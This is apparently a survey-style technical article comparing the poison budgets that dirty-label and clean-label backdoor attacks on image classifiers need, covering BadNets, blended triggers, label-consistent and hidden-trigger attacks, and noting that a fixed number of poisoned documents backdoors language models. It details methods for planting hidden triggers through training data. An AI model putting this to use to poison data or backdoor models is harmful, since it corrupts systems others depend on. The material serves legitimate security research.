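# How many poisoned examples dirty-label and clean-label backdoor attacks need for the same success rate

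## Labels, poison budgets and attack success: what is being compared

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples, called poisoned examples or poisons, to a machine-learning model's training data. The model learns from them to give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in an input. It behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For these models, the attacker's chosen answer is one of the classes, called the target class.

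In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what is still the standard example of a backdoor attack. They trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs with a small sticker digitally added and the label changed to "speed limit". Then they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within one percentage point of that of a detector trained on clean data.

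The poisons in that attack carried false labels. Later attackers tried using correct labels, which are usually thought to make attacks less effective. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states that attacks with correct labels need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. Since both the poisoning rate and the success rate differ in that comparison, finding out how many more poisoned examples correct labels require means counting them at the same success rate.

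### How the two kinds of poison are made

The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants a model trained on it to classify a cat as an airplane, the target class, when the photograph contains a trigger, such as a small black-and-white pattern in one corner. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to photographs from other classes, such as cats, changes their labels to "airplane" and puts them into the training set. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to photographs of airplanes and leaves their labels unchanged.

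When a dirty-label attack labels a picture of a cat "airplane", only the trigger connects the picture to the label, so the trigger becomes what *Checkerboard* (2026) calls "a strong discriminative shortcut". *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses the same two classes and explains that a model has difficulty fitting the cat to the label and relies on the trigger instead. In a clean-label attack, the picture labelled "airplane" really shows an airplane, with features such as wings. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a model which can recognise the picture from such features has little need to connect the trigger with the class. Many clean-label attackers therefore distort the picture as well as adding a trigger, or compute a special trigger. They usually work within a perturbation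 bound, the largest change they may make to any pixel. Researchers write the bound as a fraction of 255, the top of the pixel scale; 16/255 is common.

Definitions of "clean-label" differ slightly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls an attack clean-label if the legitimate trainer does the labelling. Turner and colleagues require that every poisoned example look correctly labelled to a human. The two definitions mostly agree. But if the attacker distorts a picture of an airplane beyond recognition and the trainer labels it "airplane", the attack is clean-label under the first definition and not under the second, because the label no longer looks correct.

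In a third kind of attack, called a clean-image attack, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves every training image alone. The trigger is a feature that some of the images already contain. Despite the similar name, it is the reverse of a clean-label attack, and it suits a dishonest contractor hired to label a company's images.

Attackers often have no choice but to accept the clean-label restriction. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves poisoned images on the internet for a victim to collect and label. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) considers a data supplier responsible for a single class. In *NARCISSUS* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues give the case of a face-recognition system whose users each send in their own photographs, so a malicious user can tamper only with images of their own face.

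The other reason to use clean labels is that inspection may expose false ones. Turner and colleagues hid 100 dirty-label poisons among 50,000 images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and looked at the training examples it fitted worst. About 20 of the worst 300 were poisons, and several of these had plainly wrong labels. But this motive weakens as the number of poisons falls. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that false labels may go unnoticed when they make up a very small part of the data, so an attacker who needs only a few dozen poisons may see little reason to avoid false labels.

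### Poison counts, poison rates and the 1/k ceiling

Write n for the poison count, the number of poisoned training examples; N for the size of the whole training set; and N_t for the number of examples in the target class. The dataset poison rate is n/N, and the class poison rate is n/N_t. If the dataset is balanced, with k classes of equal size, then N_t = N/k, and one rate follows from the other:

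class poison rate = k × dataset poison rate

The factor k is easy to overlook and can be large. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the dataset in both CIFAR-10 (25 images) and Tiny-ImageNet (50 images), which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. But a CIFAR-10 class holds 5,000 images and a Tiny-ImageNet class only 500, so the same dataset rate takes up twenty times as much of the target class in Tiny-ImageNet. In their third dataset, PubFig, which holds photographs of public figures, they poisoned three images, or 0.024% of the dataset.

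| Dataset | Images | Classes | Poison count | Dataset poison rate | Class poison rate | Most a clean-label attacker can poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% of the data (5,000 images) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% of the data (500 images) |
| PubFig | 12,454 | 83 | 3 | 0.024% | about 2%, for a class of average size | about 1.2% of the data (150 images) |

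The last column follows from the definition of a clean-label attack. Every poison must already belong to the target class, so n cannot exceed N_t. In a balanced dataset, N_t is N/k, so the dataset poison rate n/N cannot exceed 1/k. Dirty-label attacks have no such limit because they relabel images from the other classes and add them to the target class. Zeng and colleagues put the poison rates in most earlier work at between 5% and 20%. If these are shares of the whole dataset, no clean-label attacker could reach them on Tiny-ImageNet, or exceed 10% on CIFAR-10.

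The ceiling assumes that the attacker alters images already in the dataset. An attacker who can add new airplane images makes the class larger and the dataset unbalanced, so the ceiling becomes the target class's share of the final training set. In practice, attacks run into problems before they reach 1/k. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every ordinary test image of that class, which any owner would notice. An attacker may also have access to only part of the class. *Wicked Oddities* includes tests with access to 20% and 50% of it, which lowers the ceiling on CIFAR-10 to 2% and 5% of the data.

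Papers use different denominators to calculate the "poisoning rate". *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) uses the size of the target class. The clean-label experiments in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) do the same, so 1% of a class of 6,075 table rows is about 60 poisons. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5% can therefore mean 250 images if the denominator is the whole training set, 25 if it is the target class, or 225 if it is all the other classes.

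A smaller discrepancy arises when attackers keep the original images and add poisoned copies, as Gu and colleagues did with handwritten digits. Guo and colleagues count the poisons in the denominator, so adding 5,000 copies to 50,000 images gives a rate of 9.1%, while dividing by the original size would give 10%. The difference is negligible when there are only a few dozen poisons.

The poison count avoids these problems and is the better unit for comparing two attacks on the same dataset. Sometimes it also determines whether an attack succeeds. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents worked on language models of very different sizes, although the poisoned share of the training text varied about twentyfold.

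### Attack success and the equal-success ratio

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Let f be the trained model, T(x) the input x with the trigger added, y the true class of x and t the target class. In the form that Turner and colleagues give,

ASR = Pr( f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t )

The condition after the bar excludes airplanes from the test, because a model that labels a triggered airplane as an airplane is correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition and includes all test inputs in its formula. An attack that does nothing would then score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, or about 50% with two classes, provided the model still recognises the triggered airplanes.

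Other choices also affect the reported attack success rate (ASR). *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, which makes success harder to reach. An all-to-one attack is meant to redirect inputs from every other class to the target class, while a one-to-one attack is meant to redirect only those from a single source class. Zeng and colleagues score the one-to-one attacks in their comparison on the source class alone. On CIFAR-10, an ASR of 90% therefore covers nine classes for an all-to-one attack but only one for a one-to-one attack scored this way. The unpoisoned-model baseline is the ASR that the same trigger achieves on a model trained without poison. It matters because part of a trigger's success may not be due to the poisons if the trigger already resembles the target class.

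With a definition of ASR settled, the equal-success budget n(s) is the smallest poison count at which an attack reaches a stated success rate s. The price of correct labels is then the ratio

R(s) = n_clean(s) / n_dirty(s)

where both attacks face the same dataset, model and training procedure. A value of 10 means that the clean-label attacker needs ten poisons for every one the dirty-label attacker needs.

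Few experiments measure R(s) directly. Researchers more often fix the budget and report the two success rates, which don't determine the ratio. Suppose that with 25 poisons a dirty-label attack reaches 90% and its clean-label counterpart reaches 5%. Then R(90%) is above 1, but whether it is 3 or 300 depends on how the clean-label attack's success rate changes with more poisons, which nobody has yet tested.

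The ratio also changes with s, because success does not rise in proportion to the budget. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) tests the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, using its own method to choose which images to poison. ASR was 91.8% with 50 poisons, 93.6% with 100, 96.7% with 250 and 98.4% with 500. So 50 images or fewer are enough for s = 90%, while s = 98% takes between 250 and 500, at least five times as many for a gain of eight points. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that extra poison helps most when the budget is small, in attacks on graph data. R(s) would be constant only if the clean-label curve of success against budget were the dirty-label curve stretched along the budget axis by a constant factor, and there is no general reason to expect that.

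Testing only a few widely spaced budgets makes the ratio even less precise. Turner and colleagues tried 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 poisons per class. If a dirty-label attack first succeeded at 75 poisons and a clean-label attack at 1,250, dividing the two would give a ratio of about 17. But the smallest budget that works could be anywhere from 21 to 75 for the dirty-label attack and from 301 to 1,250 for the clean-label attack, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 60.

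The ratio is undefined when one of the attacks never reaches s. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the ASR of a clean-label attack on a hate-speech classifier rose from 0 to 0.6 as the poison rate went from 0.5% to 10%, with the curve flattening beyond 5%. For s = 90%, this curve gives only a lower bound, since the clean-label budget, if one exists, is larger than any tested.

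On datasets with many classes, the 1/k ceiling can make a clean-label attack fail at every available budget. A clean-label attacker who alters existing images can poison at most N_t of them, so no experiment of this kind can show a ratio above N_t / n_dirty(s). If a dirty-label attack needs 50 poisons, the largest observable ratio is 100 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. A clean-label attack that would need 600 images on Tiny-ImageNet therefore shows up as a failure rather than as a ratio of 12.

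## Experiments that keep the trigger and change only the label

The most direct way to measure how much correct labels weaken a backdoor attack is to take a working dirty-label attack and put its trigger on correctly labeled images of the target class instead. Turner et al. and Zeng et al. both did this on CIFAR-10, using triggers from the 2017 dirty-label attacks.

### What the first dirty-label attacks needed

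Gu and colleagues had little reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. In their scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a model, and the company is the attacker. It can add mislabelled images, change the training settings, or set the model's parameters directly. In one test they used MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they tried all 90 pairs of source digit and target digit. Even for the least successful pair, the model gave only 0.09% of triggered images a label other than the target. In some runs they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

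The attack still worked when poisons made up 10% of the training images, or at least 6,000 digits on MNIST. There is no reason to think this is close to the smallest number that would work. In the traffic-sign experiments, three different stickers each caused between 90% and 94% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs, but Gu and colleagues did not vary the number of poisons to see how few would be enough.

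*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* is a better reference point, because its attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip in a small number of images. The victim is a face-recognition system trained on photographs of 1,283 people, about 600,000 images in all. The attacker makes each poison by blending a pattern k into an ordinary face x:

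poisoned image = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The attacker blends a pattern into an image and labels the result as the target person. The blend ratio α sets how visible the pattern is. The experiments used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. The attacker can blend the pattern faintly into the training images, which somebody might inspect, and more strongly into the test images. The table gives the ASR for four combinations.

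| Pattern | α in training | α at test | 115 poisons | 230 poisons | 577 poisons | 1,154 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 48.03% | 92.96% | 94.01% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 91.79% | 99.89% | 99.92% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 74.70% | 75.02% | 93.15% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 100% |

The two rows for random noise describe the same poisoned models. With the fainter test trigger, the attacker needs between 578 and 1,154 poisoned examples to reach 90% success. With the stronger one, 115 are enough, and fewer might be. The number the dirty-label attack needs therefore differs at least fivefold, even though only the test trigger has changed.

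The choice of pattern matters as much. In another experiment, the attacker pasted glasses onto the faces, faintly in training and at full strength in the test. Medium-sized purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90% with 57 poisons, while black-framed glasses needed about ten times as many, perhaps because they cover less of the face. The victim's training procedure matters too. When the victim started from a pretrained face model and retrained only its last layer, the Hello Kitty attack needed 1,154 poisons to reach 92.7%, up from 230 for a similar result. The random-noise attack needed 11, down from 115.

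The paper also reports an attack that succeeded every time with five poisoned examples, but its trigger is one particular photograph with slight noise added. The model only has to learn that this photograph belongs to the target person, rather than learn a pattern that overrides any face, so five is not a fair comparison for all-to-one attacks.

A dirty-label attack can thus need from about a dozen to about a thousand poisons, and a comparison with clean labels is informative only if the trigger, the model and the strength of the test trigger stay the same. This dataset would be poorly suited to that comparison because it has on average fewer than 470 images per person, too few for a clean-label attacker who alters existing images to match the two larger budgets in the table for a typical target.

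### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

Image classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For a single image, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the image's assigned label. If the model is already confident in that label, the loss is close to zero and training on the image changes the model little. Turner and colleagues base their account of backdoors on this property. They argue that training gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, so examples that are hard to classify have more influence on the finished model.

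A model with two features shows the effect on a trigger. Suppose the model decides between "airplane" and "not airplane" using a score

z = c + w·t

where c is the evidence from the content of the image, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and w is the weight the model gives to the trigger. The probability of "airplane" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For an image labelled "airplane" that contains the trigger, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p). One step of gradient descent with learning rate λ therefore raises w by

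λ·(1 − p)

Suppose the trigger's weight, w, starts at zero. A clean-label poison is a photograph of an airplane labelled "airplane". From the image's content, the model assigns that label probability p = 0.95, so the poison raises w by 0.05λ. A dirty-label poison is a cat labelled "airplane". The model assigns that label p = 0.01, so the poison raises w by 0.99λ, about twenty times as much. In a network with ten classes, the same factor, 1 − p, determines how strongly an image raises the score of its assigned label.

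The factor of twenty describes one training step and does not predict the final budget. At the very start of training the model can't tell airplanes from cats, so p is about the same for both poisons and so are the pushes. Later on, the gap can become much wider than twenty. In this example a triggered cat counts as an airplane once w exceeds 4.6, because the cat's content contributes a score of −4.6. If the content scores stay fixed and the steps are small, the number of steps needed to raise w from zero to a value W is approximately

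(1/λ)·[W + e^c·(e^W − 1)]

With λ = 0.1 and W = 4.6, the mislabelled cat takes about 56 steps. The airplane takes about 18,700, more than 300 times as many, because its push shrinks further as the trigger adds to a score that was already high. A real network's content scores keep changing, and it trains on thousands of other images at the same time, so neither 20 nor 300 is a forecast. But the example shows that the ratio at one step can be far from the ratio over a whole training run.

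The two attacks also differ in which images carry the trigger. Dirty-label poisons, unlike clean-label ones, resemble the inputs on which the attacker will later use the backdoor. To fit a triggered cat labelled "airplane", the model has to give the trigger more weight than the cat's features, which is what the attacker needs at test time. It can fit a triggered airplane without using the trigger at all. Experiments that "change only the label" can't separate this difference from the effect of the label, because a correct label requires an image from the target class, so the image changes too.

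### What the statistical bounds cover

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on how well a backdoor can work. In its setup, there are two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and the attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ. To poison an example, the attacker shifts its input by a fixed vector η, the trigger, and sets its label to 0 whatever its true class. The paper measures failure by the risk, which is the average loss between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. On triggered inputs, the correct prediction is the attacker's label.

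They assume that each class becomes less dense away from its mean, that the loss function is smooth enough, and that the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the class means in its direction. Under these conditions,

risk on triggered inputs ≤ r/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^a

Here r is the model's risk on the poisoned data as a whole, and C and a are constants that depend on the loss function. The quantity h is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes this more likely. A longer trigger makes h smaller, as does one that points in a direction where ordinary data thin out quickly, since few ordinary inputs then resemble triggered ones.

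Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that such resemblance limits the attack. If the trigger moves inputs into a region where ordinary examples of the other class are common, more training data cannot remove the conflict between the triggered inputs and those examples. Together, the bounds show that success depends on the share of poisons, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. This fits the face-recognition results, where changing the trigger pattern changed the number of poisoned examples needed about tenfold.

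The bounds help less in predicting a poison count. With 25 poisons in CIFAR-10, ρ is 0.05% and 1/ρ is 2,000. Even if h were zero, the upper bound would guarantee a risk below 10% on triggered inputs only if the overall risk r were below 0.005%. An attack can succeed without meeting this condition, because the actual risk on triggered inputs can be lower than the upper bound.

The main theorems also do not compare dirty with clean labels. They assume an attacker who relabels every poison, and Wang and colleagues cover attacks that keep the original labels only in an appendix. The term r/ρ arises because poisons make up a share ρ of the training distribution, so the average error on them cannot exceed the overall error divided by ρ. This limits the error at test time only if the triggered test inputs come from the same distribution as the poisons. They do not in a clean-label attack, where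 the poisons are airplanes and the test inputs are cats, dogs and ships, so a model can have a very low error on the poisons and still ignore the trigger on everything else.

### The paired results on CIFAR-10

Turner and colleagues used the trigger from BadNets, a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image, and targeted each of the ten classes in turn. With dirty labels, about 75 poisons, or 0.15% of the dataset, were enough for what they call a very successful attack. They also put the same kind of pattern on images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. This clean-label version was ineffective at 75 poisons, and at 1,250, a quarter of the target class, its ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

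Zeng and colleagues tested more triggers but fewer budgets. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image-classification network, on CIFAR-10 with "bird" as the target class, and averaged each result over three runs. They compared triggers including the BadNets patch, the blended trigger and an earlier smooth trigger, which lacks the high-frequency detail that some detectors rely on. The table gives all their pairs, along with the ASR they list for a model trained without poison. They list one such ASR per dataset, so it is only a rough baseline for any single trigger.

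| Dataset | Trigger | Poison count | Dirty-label ASR | Clean-label ASR | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets patch | 25 | 88.12% | 2.60% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 25 | 77.99% | 1.40% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth | 400 | 90.13% | 12.71% | 0.44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets patch | 50 | 0.39% | 0.23% | 0.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 50 | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.13% |
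| PubFig | BadNets patch | 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PubFig | Blended | 3 | 30.17% | 1.55% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned examples, switching to correct labels removes nearly all of the attack's effect. Faint triggers can't explain this, because both triggers worked at the same strength in the dirty-label runs. The BadNets patch replaces pixels entirely, and the blended pattern may change a pixel by up to 51/255, about three times the usual perturbation bound of 16/255. The trigger that Zeng and colleagues designed in the same paper does much better with clean labels, so the result concerns triggers chosen without regard to the target class.

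The smooth trigger is harder to learn than the BadNets patch with either kind of label. With dirty labels, it reaches an ASR of about 90% at 400 poisons, while the BadNets patch reaches 88% with one-sixteenth as many. When the labels are correct, 400 poisons make up 8% of the target class and raise the ASR to 12.71%, which is clearly above the unpoisoned model's rate but of little use to an attacker.

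Zeng and colleagues also increased the clean-label budget to see when the older triggers would start to work. With 70% of the target class poisoned, or 3,500 images, the clean-label BadNets and blended attacks both had an ASR above 90%. But the model's accuracy on ordinary images of the target class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while no other class was below 89%, so an owner who compared accuracy by class would see that something was wrong. The dirty-label attacks with 25 poisons did not change the target class's accuracy.

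Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *COMBAT*, tested the clean-label BadNets attack between these points, with 2,500 poisons, or half of the target class. Its ASR was 5.49%, compared with 0.79% with 25 poisons. Combined with Zeng and colleagues' results, this would mean that the attack goes from almost useless to very effective as the poisoned share of the class rises from 50% to 70%. Such a jump is possible, but the two teams used different target classes, network versions and training settings. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the attack passed 50% ASR on one target class with no more than 1,250 poisons, so the choice of class alone can make a large difference.

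### Rough equal-success ratios

These results allow rough estimates of R(s), the number of clean-label poisons needed for each dirty-label poison at success rate s. For s = 50%, the replication by Turner and colleagues gives a lower bound. The dirty-label attack needs at most 75 poisons, and for nine of the ten target classes the clean-label attack needs more than 1,250. So for those nine classes

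R(50%) > 1,250 / 75 ≈ 16.7

The true ratio could be much higher, since 75 may be more than the dirty-label attack needs and 1,250 is less than the clean-label attack needs. If 25 dirty-label poisons were enough here too, the bound would rise to 50. For the tenth class the ratio might be smaller, because the clean-label attack succeeded there at some budget between 76 and 1,250. Turner and colleagues describe the dirty-label attack with 75 poisons as very effective but give no percentage in the text, so the estimate assumes its success rate passed 50%.

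The results of Zeng and colleagues allow an estimate near s = 90%. The dirty-label BadNets attack reaches 88% with 25 poisons, and the clean-label version passes 90% with about 3,500:

R(90%) ≈ 3,500 / 25 = 140

Both numbers are approximate. The dirty-label attack was still two points short of 90%, and the last few points can take many more poisons. If it needs 50 poisons to get there, the ratio falls to 70. The clean-label attack may also have passed 90% somewhat before 3,500. Huynh and colleagues report a failure at 2,500, which suggests that it didn't pass much earlier, though their setup was different. With 2,500 to 3,500 clean-label poisons and 25 to 50 dirty-label ones, the ratio lies between 50 and 140, so the data allow an estimate only about as precise as "on the order of 100".

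The two estimates are compatible, because one is a lower bound at 50% success and the other is a rough value at 90%. Neither accounts for the accuracy lost on the target class. If the attacker must also keep that accuracy within a point or two of normal, 3,500 poisons are too many. These experiments don't show that any number of clean-label poisons would meet both requirements, so the ratio may not exist for that attacker.

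A ratio of 100 for the BadNets patch also can't be carried over to other triggers. If the dirty-label attack with the smooth trigger needs about 400 poisons for 90% success, the largest ratio an experiment could show is 12.5, because the target class has only 5,000 images. The measured pair shows only that the clean-label attack needs more than 400 poisons, so the ratio is above 1. The ratio for the blended trigger is harder to determine because Zeng and colleagues report 78% success for the dirty-label attack with 25 poisons and more than 90% for the clean-label attack with 3,500. Those counts again give a ratio of 140, but at different success rates. The dirty-label attack would need more than 25 poisons to reach 90%, which would lower the ratio.

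### Budgets at which both versions fail

On Tiny-ImageNet with 50 poisons, the attacks fail with either kind of label. Dirty-label BadNets has a success rate of 0.39% and the dirty-label blended attack 0.47%, compared with 0.13% for the unpoisoned model. The clean-label blended attack reaches 0.52%, but its 0.05-point lead over the dirty-label version is not meaningful. On PubFig with three poisons, BadNets scores zero with either label, while the blended attack reaches 30.17% with dirty labels and 1.55% with clean ones.

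The two attacks perform equally on Tiny-ImageNet because the budget is too small for either to work, so the tie doesn't show that an attack with correct labels needs no extra poisoned examples. To measure how many more it needs, an experiment has to use budgets where the dirty-label attack already works. Zeng and colleagues chose their budgets to show that their own attack needs very few poisoned examples.

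The PubFig result also shows why a low poison rate can mislead. Three images are 0.024% of that dataset. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the dirty-label attack with sunglasses passed a 90% success rate with 57 images, about 0.01% of a much larger collection of faces. The poison rate was less than half as high, but the model had nineteen times as many poisoned images to learn the trigger from.

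Testing larger budgets on Tiny-ImageNet would show whether the gap reappears. But dirty-label attacks with these two triggers need more than 50 poisons on that dataset, so the 1/k ceiling would keep any measured ratio below 10.

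## Clean-label attacks that rework the poisoned images: label-consistent, hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent

A model learns very little from a trigger pasted onto ordinary airplane photographs, because it can recognise the airplanes without the trigger. An attacker who cannot change the labels can still change the photographs, as three attacks published between 2019 and 2021 do. The attacker can choose any trigger, and alters images of the target class so that each one affects training much as a mislabelled image would but still looks like an airplane to a person.

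### Making the images harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues call their method the label-consistent attack. The attacker distorts an image of the target class until a classifier has trouble recognising it, and then adds the trigger. One way to distort it is with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that makes a classifier fail. The attacker trains a separate classifier with parameters θ, takes an image x with its correct label y, and computes

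x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the classifier's loss. In words, the attacker looks for the image within distance ε of the original that the classifier gets most wrong. The search takes 100 small steps that raise the loss, and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, measured as straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, so an evenly spread change of this size moves each value by about 5.4, although some values may move much further.

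The other way uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn vectors of numbers into realistic images. The attacker finds a vector z₁ that reproduces the airplane and a vector z₂ that reproduces an image from another class, and generates an image between them:

x = G((1 − τ)·z₁ + τ·z₂)

At τ = 0 this is roughly the original airplane, and at τ = 1 the other image. Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2, at which the pictures still matched their labels. (The formula printed in their paper swaps the two weights, but the example images follow the order given here.)

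The two-feature model from the previous section shows why distorting the images helps. In that model, an airplane poison raises the trigger's weight by λ·(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "airplane". If distortion cuts p from 0.95 to 0.05, the first increase in the trigger's weight is 19 times as large. With the same numbers as before, the steps needed to build up the weight fall from about 18,700 to about 98, not far from the 56 for a mislabelled cat. This assumes that the victim's model doesn't learn to recognise the distorted airplanes during training.

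Turner and colleagues tested that assumption by tracking the victim's loss on 300 poisoned automobiles. With the trigger, the loss on these images was similar to the loss on clean images and often much lower, but without it the loss stayed high throughout training. So the model was labelling the distorted automobiles correctly because of the trigger, not because it had learned to recognise them. The pattern was the same for the other nine classes.

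Adversarial perturbations worked better than the GAN, especially when the allowed changes were large. This may be because GAN images tend to be blurry, and a model can learn from them to use the trigger only when an image has no clear features of its own. The model may then ignore the trigger on a clear photograph. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn that the trigger outweighs them. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. A little noise on the poisons generally strengthened the attack, but a lot of noise, which wipes out the image's features, made it ineffective.

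Turner and colleagues passed 50% ASR on five of the ten classes with 75 adversarially perturbed poisons. When they pasted the trigger onto unaltered images, 1,250 poisons were too few to reach 50% on nine of the ten classes. The perturbations therefore cut the number of poisons needed for 50% ASR by a factor of more than 16 on at least four classes.

The effect on R(50%), the equal-success ratio, is harder to determine because the dirty-label attack may need fewer than 75 poisons. If it needs 25, the number Zeng and colleagues used, the ratio is at most 3 for five of the classes and above 3 for the other five. If it needs fewer than 25 to reach 50% success, the ratios are higher.

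These results apply to a fully visible trigger in one corner and to training without the common practice of using randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images (data augmentation). With the "dog" class as the target, Turner and colleagues tried fainter triggers that change each pixel by only 16, 32 or 64. These failed with 75 poisons but worked with 300. With 300, success rose as the trigger's strength increased from 16 to 64, but raising it to 255 made little further difference.

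Augmentation made the one-corner trigger almost useless, since a crop can cut it off and a flip moves it to the other side. Turner and colleagues therefore repeated the pattern in all four corners. With this trigger, augmentation raised the success rate, perhaps because the shifted and flipped images are harder to learn and so make the model rely more on the trigger. They needed at least 300 poisons, or 6% of the class, when they combined a faint four-corner trigger with augmentation, and they did best when they showed the trigger at full strength at test time. The number of poisons an attacker needs can therefore quadruple depending on the trigger and training procedure. They did not test the dirty-label attack with a faint trigger, so it is unknown how many more poisons that attack would need under the same conditions.

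Turner and colleagues mostly assume an attacker who knows the victim's network design and training procedure and has images from the same source. They also tested a weaker attacker, who computed the perturbations on a different kind of network trained on a different dataset with the same ten classes. This attack was less effective, but still far more effective than pasting the trigger alone. Zeng and colleagues object that earlier clean-label attacks rely on knowing the whole training set. The test of the weaker attacker shows that the victim's exact images are not essential, but this attacker still needs labelled images of all ten classes, which a contributor who supplies only one class may not have.

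### Colliding with a triggered image

The label-consistent attack leaves the trigger in the training images, where an inspector might see it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training data and use it only at test time. In their setup, the victim takes a network that someone else has trained and trains only the last layer on new images. The other layers stay fixed and convert each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those numbers alone.

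Let f be the fixed part of the network, t an image of the target class, and s̃ an image of another class, the source class, with the trigger added. The attacker looks for a poison z that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² with every pixel of z within 16/255 of t

In this technique, called feature collision, z looks to a person like the target-class image t, but the features that reach the network's last layer are close to those of the triggered source image s̃. The attacker keeps drawing fresh source images, adds the trigger at random places, pairs each one with the poison whose features are closest, and reduces the distance within each pair. This is meant to make the backdoor work on new photographs and at any position of the trigger. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics card.

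The last layer receives only features, so if the features matched perfectly, training it on z with a correct label would have the same effect as a dirty-label attack that trains it on s̃ with a false one. The equal-success ratio should then be 1, and the measurements come close to that. Saha and colleagues compared their attack with dirty-label BadNets on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 800 clean training images per class. The victim's model only had to distinguish the source class from the target class, so every triggered source image it misclassified counts as a success for the attacker.

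| Poison count | Dirty-label BadNets ASR | Hidden-trigger ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Linear interpolation between the measured points suggests that the dirty-label attack needs about 71 poisoned images for 50% success and the hidden-trigger attack about 81. For 70% success, they need about 180 and 200. The hidden-trigger attack therefore needs roughly 1.1 times as many at both success rates. But success varied across class pairs with a standard deviation of 13 to 17 percentage points, so a ratio of exactly 1 would fit the data equally well.

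Both attacks need many poisoned images in this experiment. Even with mislabelled images, 400 poisons alongside 800 clean images of the target class give only a 78% success rate, probably because a last layer trained on fixed features cannot learn a new detector for the trigger. The paper also uses inconsistent denominators, giving 100 poisons as 12.5% of the target data (100/800) but 400 as 33% (400/1,200).

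Trigger size affected success more than the size of the hidden perturbations. With 100 poisons, a square trigger 15 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image gave 37% success, a 30-pixel trigger gave 56% and a 60-pixel trigger gave 88%. Raising the perturbation bound from 8/255 to 32/255 improved success only from 54% to 58%.

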